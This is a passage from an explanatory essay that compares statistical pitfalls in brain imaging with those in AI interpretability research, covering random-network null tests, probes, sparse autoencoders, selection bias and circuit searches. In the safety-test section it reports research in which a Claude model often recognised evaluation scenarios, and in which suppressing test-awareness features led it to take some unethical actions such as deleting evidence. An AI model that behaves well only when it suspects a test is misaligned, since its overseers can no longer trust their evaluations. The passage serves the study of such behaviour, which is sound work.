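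Researchers can also change their methods quickly when they get clear advice and share a small set of tools. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* tracks ten years of meta-analyses that combine the locations of activity from many imaging studies. Each year in the early 2010s, more than 80 percent of these meta-analyses controlled the false discovery rate voxel by voxel. In 2016, Eickhoff and colleagues recommended a familywise correction for clusters instead, and researchers largely switched to it from that year.

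### Plans made in advance and predictions on new people

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the results, which limits researchers' freedom to try many analyses and report the best one. In a registered report, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers also judge the plan before the data are collected, and the journal commits at that stage to publishing the outcome whatever it is, so null results are published too. Preregistration can't show that the chosen analysis was the right one, and the 70 teams who analysed the same scans might well have preregistered 70 different plans.

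Prediction on held-out people tests a finding more directly. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues derived a pattern of brain activity from one group of volunteers and applied it unchanged to another. The pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93 percent sensitivity and specificity. Wager had defended whole-brain correlations in 2009, and here he used a method that avoids circular analysis.

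More fMRI studies claim to make predictions than test them on new data. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020) examined 100 recent fMRI studies that claimed to predict something about people, and found that 45 had only shown an association within the data used to fit the model.

### Did the controversy of 2009 matter?

Vul and Pashler wrote in 2012 that the biased correlations behind the voodoo correlations dispute were "now quite rare". They had noticed a few likely exceptions in prominent journals, but said that speakers who showed such correlations now usually added a warning and that cross-validation seemed more common than before 2009. But Borck cited their article in 2014 to support the conclusion that "hardly anything has changed" in functional neuroimaging since the dispute.

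Their article does support a gloomier view on other matters. Three years after calling for reanalyses of old data, they still knew of only the one by Poldrack and Mumford. They thought this was because scientists gain little by correcting their own published results. Most of the inflated correlations therefore stayed uncorrected in the literature, where other researchers could keep citing them.

Vul and Pashler reported their own impressions, not counts, and they had an obvious interest in believing that their paper had worked. They suggested that someone later plot the size of newly published correlations to see whether values above 0.6 had become rare. Borck wrote that the correlations were still "puzzlingly high" but gave no figures either. On the evidence we have, researchers became more careful about correcting for multiple comparisons and reporting circular correlations, but sample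 sizes grew slowly and old papers stayed as they were.

These changes are hard to credit to any one critique. The 2008 guidelines came before the controversy, and the salmon study, the cluster study and psychology's wider trouble with failed replications all encouraged similar changes. Some of the people involved had also begun to write recommendations together. *Scanning the horizon*, by Poldrack, Baker and colleagues including Nichols, Vul and Yarkoni, discussed low power, flexible analysis, software errors and the lack of direct replication.

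### What the signal itself can hide

A perfect statistical test can only establish that the BOLD signal changed. Researchers then have to infer that neural activity changed in the same direction, and the 2025 experiment by Epp and colleagues questions that step. Their claim that about 40 percent of responding voxels changed their oxygen use in the opposite direction depends on a simple relationship:

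$$\text{oxygen use} = \text{blood flow} \times \text{share extracted} \times \text{oxygen content of arterial blood}$$

When tissue needs more oxygen, it can receive more blood or take a larger share of the oxygen from the blood it already receives. Extra blood produces the usual rise in the BOLD signal. But if the tissue mainly takes a larger share, the blood leaving it contains less oxygen and the signal falls, even though the cells are working harder. In an established model, a 23 percent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 percent rise in blood flow lowers the BOLD signal by 1.3 percent.

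Epp and colleagues measured these quantities in 40 people who did arithmetic and, for comparison, an easy task with letters. Oxygen use moved against the BOLD signal in 31 percent of the voxels where the signal rose and in 66 percent of those where it fell. Thirty of the volunteers also recalled events from their own lives, which let the researchers compare the same voxels in two tasks:

| Change in the same voxels | Recalling memories | Arithmetic |
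|---|---|---|
| BOLD signal | +0.32% | −0.29% |
| Blood flow | +5.9% | −0.5% |
| Oxygen use | +3.5% | +1.7% |

An ordinary fMRI study would report that these voxels became more active during one task and less active during the other, but by this measure they used more oxygen during both. The mismatch is hard to explain by some peculiarity of the voxels, because they behaved as expected during the memory task. A smaller experiment with ten new people again found opposite changes in about 40 percent of voxels.

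The main objection is that estimates of oxygen use are very noisy. Epp and colleagues selected voxels with a significant BOLD change, but classified each one by the direction of its typical change in oxygen use, without testing whether that change differed from zero. When the true change is small, noise can easily reverse its sign. When Huth (2026) simulated signals that agreed perfectly and added moderate noise, about 40 percent of the voxels appeared to disagree.

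*Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* applied a significance test to the original data. Among voxels with a rising BOLD signal, oxygen use rose significantly in 26 percent and fell significantly in only 0.4 percent. Among those with a falling signal, it fell significantly in 14.6 percent and rose significantly in only 1.7 percent. The rest were too uncertain to classify.

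The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It calculated oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues, who had chosen their method partly to limit noise, and a reviewer asked whether this might explain why so many voxels were uncertain. Another reviewer pointed to earlier work that had traced some apparent falls in oxygen use to large veins. Even so, the figure of 40 percent looks much too high as an estimate of how often the BOLD signal truly misleads. (The dispute itself shows a change in practice, since Epp and colleagues had released their data and code, and others could check the result within months.)

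The established findings are unlikely to be overturned, because lesions, electrodes and stimulation provide evidence for the visual maps and the face area that doesn't depend on blood flow. The usual interpretation of the default mode network is less secure. Researchers have usually taken the fall in its signal during demanding tasks to mean that its cells become less active, but both analyses suggest that oxygen use often doesn't fall with the signal.

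Comparisons between groups of people may also be affected. Age, illness and medication can all affect blood vessels, so patients and healthy volunteers might differ in their BOLD signal even when their nerve cells respond identically. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), where some of the researchers work, suggests that future maps could show oxygen consumption directly, which would help in studies of ageing and psychiatric illness. Until such measurements become less noisy, recruiting more patients won't solve the problem, because a larger sample would only make a signal difference caused by blood vessels more statistically significant.

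## Do interpretability tools find structure in neural networks that have learned nothing?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have much better access to their subject than brain researchers do. They can record every number a network computes, repeat the computation exactly, and test the effect of changing any part of the network. But they still have to pick out the few numbers that matter, and their tools can produce a convincing explanation even when there is nothing to explain. They can check for this by running the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing, roughly as Bennett's team did with the salmon.

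### Reading a network's activity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them using a large set of stored values called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well.

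A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given text. No programmer decides what these numbers represent, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. One common tool is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a property of the text from the activations. To look for sentiment, for example, researchers run film reviews through the network, record one layer's activations, and train a probe to separate positive reviews from negative ones. If the probe also works on reviews it wasn't trained on, they may conclude that the layer represents sentiment.

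In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues openly modelled their scanning method, Linear Artificial Tomography, on neuroimaging. They chose stimuli and a task, recorded the network's activity, and fitted a linear model to it.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights can serve as a null model, a system that lacks the structure researchers are looking for. It has the same layers and number of weights as the trained network but has learned nothing. If a tool gives much the same result for both, that result can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

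Adebayo and colleagues applied this check in 2018 to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Some maps still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. The outline of a bird is already in the photograph, so a map that traces it can look like a good explanation of why a network answered "bird" even if the network has learned nothing. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could read linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

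*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases. It calls an error a "dead salmon" when researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know contains no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

The paper's simplest example copies the original mistake. The researchers put 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. They summarised each layer's activations as a set of components and correlated every component with the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations passed the usual cutoff of $p < 0.05$ because the researchers ran many tests and deliberately didn't correct for them. They expected a standard correction to remove these results.

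A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss, because an effect in a trained network can be far too large to be due to chance and still be no larger than the effect in a random network.

### A p-value from a hundred random networks

The paper's remedy is a test much like the permutation tests in brain imaging. The researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network. They then create $B$ random networks, train a new probe on each, and calculate the same score. The p-value is

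$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among the $B + 1$ networks. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network. If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is $4/101 \approx 0.04$. If none does, it is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

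This lower limit matters when researchers test many layers. The standard version of BERT has 12, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0042 at each layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

The researchers ran three probing tests with 100 random networks each:

| Property | Trained network | Random networks | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
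| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All weights random | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers only |
| Coordinates of named places | Pythia-160m | Embeddings kept, other weights random | Final layers |

In the sentiment test, probes on trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none did significantly better than the probes on random networks. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it may have been too weak to detect a real advantage. The trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers, but it never became significant.

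The part-of-speech probes were most accurate in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Trained BERT beat the random networks only in those layers, and by much less than it beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

The third test repeated part of a well-known study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had probed language models for signs of an internal map of the world. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. It accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates using only the embeddings, before any layer had processed them. With random layers, this fell to about 38 percent by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better, and in the final layers the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. That is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but much of the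 apparent map was already in the embeddings.

### Why guessing is the wrong baseline

A network with random weights still passes on information about its input. The word "dreadful" gets the same random embedding every time it appears, and "delightful" gets a different one. Random layers scramble these embeddings, but in the same way for every text. A probe can therefore learn which scrambled patterns go with negative words and classify many reviews correctly, even though the network itself was never trained.

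In an invented example, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, a probe on a random network gives 70 percent, and a probe on the trained network gives 76 percent. The probe on the trained network beats guessing by 26 points, but 20 of those points were available from the words themselves, and training accounts for only 6.

"The" is always an article and "quickly" is always an adverb, so a probe that can tell words apart will correctly identify the part of speech of most words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore warns against concluding that BERT's early and late layers lack information about parts of speech. Those layers contain plenty, but much of it was already in the embeddings and would survive a pass through random layers.

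The choice of null model determines what the test measures. In the place-name test, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the later layers add to them. A fully random network would have shown what training as a whole adds, including the geography in the embeddings. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. Several of these options take little compute even for large models, because they require no retraining and at most one extra pass of the texts through the network.

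Engineers who only want a working detector, such as one that flags personal data, may reasonably not care whether a probe's information comes from training or from the words themselves, as long as the probe works on new text. Comparing the trained network with a random one is still useful to them. If the random network does equally well, a simple word count might do the job with much less computation.

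### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for. When researchers don't know what to look for, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that they train on a network's activations. It learns a long list of directions, $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, and approximates each set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

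Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and for any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. The encoder calculates the strengths, and the decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers automate the checking. A language model receives passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

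Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score can tell a trained network from a random one. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They used the Pythia family of models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

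- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
- a copy with random weights but the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained versions. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

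The control shows that the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. In the control, the word "cat" had a different embedding each time it appeared, so no feature could respond to it consistently. In the random networks, "cat" always had the same embedding, which seems to have been enough for a high score.

### Why random layers preserve features

Simple algebra explains part of this result. Suppose the input to a layer really is a sum of a few features, $x = \sum_j z_j f_j$. If the layer multiplies it by a matrix of random weights $W$, the output is

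$$Wx = \sum_j z_j\,(W f_j)$$

The strengths $z_j$ are unchanged, and only the directions change. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find the same features as one trained on the input. Text has this kind of structure before any network processes it, because each word appears in only a small share of sentences.

Real layers also contain steps that this formula leaves out. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks and found that the data's structure mostly survived. In some cases, the output was easier to describe with a few features than the input was. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure in the text or create some of their own.

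A random network responds to text, and an autoencoder trained on it may describe that response correctly. The error is to conclude that the network learned this structure, when it came from the input. The salmon result was a different kind of error, because a dead fish doesn't respond to photographs and any apparent response is noise.

### Features that respond to a single word

Heap and colleagues didn't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They expected the features of trained and random networks to differ in kind, so they measured how widely each feature spreads its activity across different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $i$, the spread is the entropy

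$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had reported something similar two years earlier. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on a small one-layer model with random weights. According to a passage that a commenter quotes in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, many features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to odd subsets of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations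 for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone contains.

The commenter who quotes this passage also suggests that single-word features explain the matching scores. "Responds to the word *file*" is the easiest kind of description to write and check, so an autoencoder full of such features will score well. The commenter adds that the three sample features from random networks in the appendix to Heap and colleagues' paper all respond to single tokens.

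Evidence from trained models fits this explanation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features from five models and finds that single-token features are concentrated at the very start of the network. In entropy, features from any layer of a random network resemble those from the first layer of a trained network.

This defence is convincing within its scope. An average interpretability score favours simple features and can miss the ones that matter most, so matching averages don't show that the features are the same. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

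But the defence also weakens an argument for autoencoders, since researchers had used high interpretability scores as evidence that autoencoders discover what a network has learned. If those scores don't distinguish a trained network from a random one, they are much weaker evidence than they seemed, and the case for the features needs other evidence.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They reasoned that if an autoencoder's value lies in the features it learns, fixing those features at random should ruin it. They tried three versions:

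- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: random directions largely determine when each feature is active, but the decoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance during training.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and on the larger Llama-3-8B. For Gemma, each autoencoder had 73,728 features, with about 160 active at once in the main comparison. The partly random versions nearly matched the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90.

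The other tests measured whether the features are useful. In the probing test, the researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and measured how accurately it predicted that concept. In the editing test, they replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for one type of autoencoder in the middle of Gemma:

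| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, best five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares baseline scores with the trained autoencoder's, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the two baseline scores come from different versions. The frozen decoder came close to the trained autoencoder on probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing but fell further behind on probing. No partly random version matched the trained one on every measure.

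Across both models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, even though the researchers trained each version only three times. Training the features therefore does help, though "nearly matched" is a fair description of some scores. But random directions were enough for most of the gain over guessing on the probing test. Guessing would score 0.50, and the trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that, compared with 0.19 for the frozen decoder. Among tens of thousands of features, some will align with almost any concept by chance.

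### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking matches, but it is the least random of the three. Training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues calculated a chance of less than 1 in $10^{315}$ that any of the 73,728 directions could reach a given true feature.

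That calculation covers an exact match, and a partial match is far easier. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the rule allows training to produce

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This direction has a similarity of 0.6 with $u$, which training can set freely. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a lot while still counting as near its random start. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

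The other two versions are stricter but still not fully random. The frozen decoder has an encoder that learns which random directions to combine, and every version works on the activations of a trained network, so the scores partly reflect what that network learned. The frozen encoder, whose features respond to largely random patterns, did clearly worse on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7.

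### When the score is at fault

Some of the matches are due more to the tests than to the autoencoders. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder autoencoder reconstructed none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance. Yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. The editing score averages success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5.

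Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. Chanin found the others noisy and poor at separating better autoencoders from worse ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point to a related problem with interpretability scores, which depend on how well language models write and apply the feature's description as well as on the feature itself.

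Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders, but one of their experiments gives a more direct reason to doubt autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four types reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

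The researchers knew which features the artificial data contained, so they could count the ones the autoencoder missed. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features behind them. Rare features are a particular concern for safety research, because a model may seldom show the behaviour that researchers most want to detect.

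### Random features in a safety test

Researchers can also test a feature by changing it and watching what the model does. This test needs a control too, because a large enough change in any direction might disturb the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 safety report, includes such a control.

The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. It never did, but in more than 80 percent of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising tests. To find out, the researchers selected ten autoencoder features that seemed related to fiction, fakery or testing. They derived four more directions by subtraction, much as in an fMRI contrast. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional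 scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn while the model responded.

Suppressing any of these features significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of unethical actions from zero to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features with equal strength reduced the mentions less and produced no unethical actions. In a separate set of 50 simulated conversations, the strongest effects were again much larger than those of random features.

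This is good evidence that a push of that strength does not by itself make the model misbehave, but ten random features are a small sample. By the formula from the probing tests, a chosen feature that beats all ten has a p-value of $1/11 \approx 0.09$. Even if a quarter of all features could cause unethical actions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. The control also matched the strength of only the autoencoder features, because the researchers scaled the four subtraction directions differently.

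A random control can't show that a feature's label is right. Suppressing the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" might make the model less likely to notice tests, or it might directly weaken the model's ethical behaviour. Anthropic thought the second possibility unlikely, because neither the features nor the prompts used to derive the subtraction directions seemed to refer to good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

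The effect also varied between tests and models. In scenarios about financial crime, suppressing the same kinds of directions produced no unethical actions. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that in a similar Anthropic experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often but its rate of misbehaviour barely changed. Hua tentatively suggests that Anthropic had changed the training, so that the model relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

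Anthropic still uses such features in safety reports. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), the report on Claude Mythos Preview studies misbehaviour with both autoencoder features and "emotion vectors", directions that supposedly represent emotions. But the report doesn't give results from both methods for the episodes that matter most for safety, so readers can't check whether the methods agree on them.

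## Do interpretability studies select their results the way early brain imaging did?

A tool can pass the random-network test and still mislead if researchers report only its best results. A sparse autoencoder gives them tens of thousands of features to choose from, about as many as a brain scan has voxels. They also choose how to search for the parts of the network that matter and how to label those parts.

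### The best of 16,000 random features

Suppose a researcher uses 100 prompts, half of them deceptive, to search an autoencoder's 16,000 features for one that detects deception, and every feature is noise. With 100 prompts, the correlation between a noise feature and the label has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The largest of 16,000 of these correlations is usually about four standard deviations from zero, so the best feature will have a correlation of about 0.4. On 100 new prompts, that feature's correlation will probably be between −0.2 and 0.2, with an average of zero.

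A Bonferroni correction would reject most of these false discoveries, because it requires a correlation of about 0.45 here. But as in fMRI, selection still exaggerates the effects that pass. Measuring the chosen feature on new prompts removes this bias. Using more prompts also helps. With 10,000 prompts, the best noise feature would reach a correlation of only about 0.04.

The bias is small when there are few candidates. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured it for probes on 12 layers of each model. Choosing the best layer on the test data instead of held-out data raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoided the bias by choosing among 32 layers with the training data and then testing the probe on separate datasets.

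### Decoy features

Even a study designed to improve the statistics can include a circular comparison. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to the sentiment of film reviews in a small Pythia model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and built a decoy, called a knockoff, for each. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real features but add no information about sentiment. A single regression then predicts sentiment from the real features and the decoys together, and each real feature gets the score

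$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its weight in the regression and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its decoy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a given margin is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by that margin. Enkhbayar set the margin for a false discovery rate of 10 percent, and 129 features passed.

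This is a sensible way to test many features, provided the decoys are realistic. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but autoencoder features are never negative and often exactly zero. The stated error rate might therefore be wrong, as it was when fMRI software assumed a Gaussian curve.

Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features scored 5.4 times as high as the rejected ones, and treats this as evidence that the selection worked. But the selected features have higher scores by definition. Comparing the top quarter of a set of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with the rest in the same way gives a ratio of about 2. To show that the 129 features are better, Enkhbayar would need to score them again on new reviews.

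### Names that fail on new text

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment that separates selection from testing. The researchers trained autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models, using 1,200 passages split into three parts. They used the first part for training. On the second, they named each feature after the token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual frequency, right after the feature was active. They accepted a name if the token was more than four times as common there as usual. They tested the names on the third part.

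They first checked the naming rule on 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features. It rejected all of them. Then they took the 600 real features with the highest scores and removed each feature's contribution while the model read the third part of the text. If the name is right, this should harm predictions of the named token more than other predictions. The test statistic was

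$$S = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{named token}} - \Delta L_{\text{other tokens}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the increase in the model's prediction error. A name passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and removing the feature made predictions of the named token worse.

The researchers could test 405 of the 600 features. The names of 45 percent passed a test of what the feature does, compared with 0.5 percent for control features that were about as active but had different names. The names therefore contain real information, but more than half of them failed, even though the naming rule had rejected every null. The researchers consider null controls insufficient for this reason, since they can show that a rule rejects meaningless features but not that the names it accepts are correct. These nulls were also easy to reject, as none scored above 1.2, while the real features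 used to make some of them scored 137 or more.

The 45 percent figure could be too low or too high. Removing a feature may have too little effect to detect, and when the researchers instead switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65 percent of the names passed. But many of the 600 names were too rare in the third part to test, and counting those as failures lowers the share to 31 percent.

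The researchers also chose their main outcome in advance, but they made seven changes to the analysis after seeing the first result, 46 percent against 7 percent for the controls. They list every change, so readers can see that the gap was large both before and after the changes. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets a stricter rule, which bars researchers from running a test on the same data that led them to choose it. It registered its main comparisons in advance and labelled later ones exploratory.

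Kriegeskorte and colleagues found circular analysis, also called double dipping, in 42 percent of the fMRI papers they reviewed. We have no such count for interpretability. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for handling double dipping, describes it as still common in science, but the evidence it cites comes from neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

### One task and 15,840 analyses

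A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. To find it, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. They test an edge by running the network on a normal prompt with that edge's signal replaced, for example by the signal from an altered prompt that lacks the necessary information. They discard the edge if the output barely changes, and the edges they keep form the circuit.

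Like the analysis of a brain scan, this search involves many choices with no single right answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much these choices matter, with a design much like Carp's study of 6,912 fMRI pipelines. It used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 32,491 edges, and the task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with the right name.

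Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score edges, what to replace their signals with and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the preset standard.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions. Mahale therefore wrote a program that turned each circuit into a short statement for such a document, giving the layers mainly responsible and whether the circuit was small or spread out. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different statements is

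$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, with 41 percent of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, with 28 percent, attributed it to late layers. Agreeing on one of the choices in advance would not have helped much:

| What all the analyses share | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
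| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The method for scoring edges | 70.2% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in circuit size. But the last figure averages in very large circuits, which always led to the same statement. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, pairs of equal size still disagreed 34 to 58 percent of the time.

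These percentages describe possible analyses, not published ones. Like Carp, Mahale gave every combination equal weight, although researchers may rarely use some of them. Mahale reports that the preset standard removed far more circuits under some measures of success than under others, so one measure accounts for 52 percent of those that remained, and that circuits of equal size were more consistent than random ones. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale also cites a conflict in the published literature, taken from Lan and colleagues, in which two papers reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct.

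### Do different circuits do different things?

When 70 teams analysed the same brain scans, their maps looked very different after thresholding but much more alike before it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that there can also be underlying agreement between different circuits.

Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model reads a series of random words, then sees the first five again and has to supply the word that originally followed them. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed condition, and took three samples from each. With five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. For each model, they changed the words but kept the search method and its settings the same.

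In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on the one it came from. Edges found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits were different versions of one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small networks to use two different rules and found that they could distinguish the two with the tests.

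Mahale replied that interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For Mahale's circuits, it was 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed with each other on 78 to 93 percent of examples and were right 88 to 96 percent of the time on average. Two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The kappa for Makou and colleagues' circuits may therefore also be close to zero, although the circuits work almost equally well on each other's data. A low kappa means that the circuits' errors are unrelated, which can happen even when the circuits share a mechanism. But Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them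 probably capture little of what the network does.

Both studies may be right, because Makou and colleagues changed the words while Mahale changed the method. A single circuit is weak evidence that a network performs a task in one particular way. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. They also recommend testing only those edges. Many studies instead leave all of a selected component's outgoing connections intact, which inflated the accuracy of the shared core by up to 85 points in this experiment.

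Mahale suggests that anyone who files a claim about a circuit should list the reasonable settings and report how many of them support the claim. A regulator could then require agreement of, say, 80 percent. This avoids arguments about which setting is correct, but the result depends on who writes the list.

### From a feature's name to the model's state

Researchers often name a feature after the passages where it is most active. If the top twenty passages all involve deception, they may call it a deception feature and later treat its activity as a sign that the model is deceiving someone. This is a reverse inference, like concluding from active amygdalas that voters were anxious.

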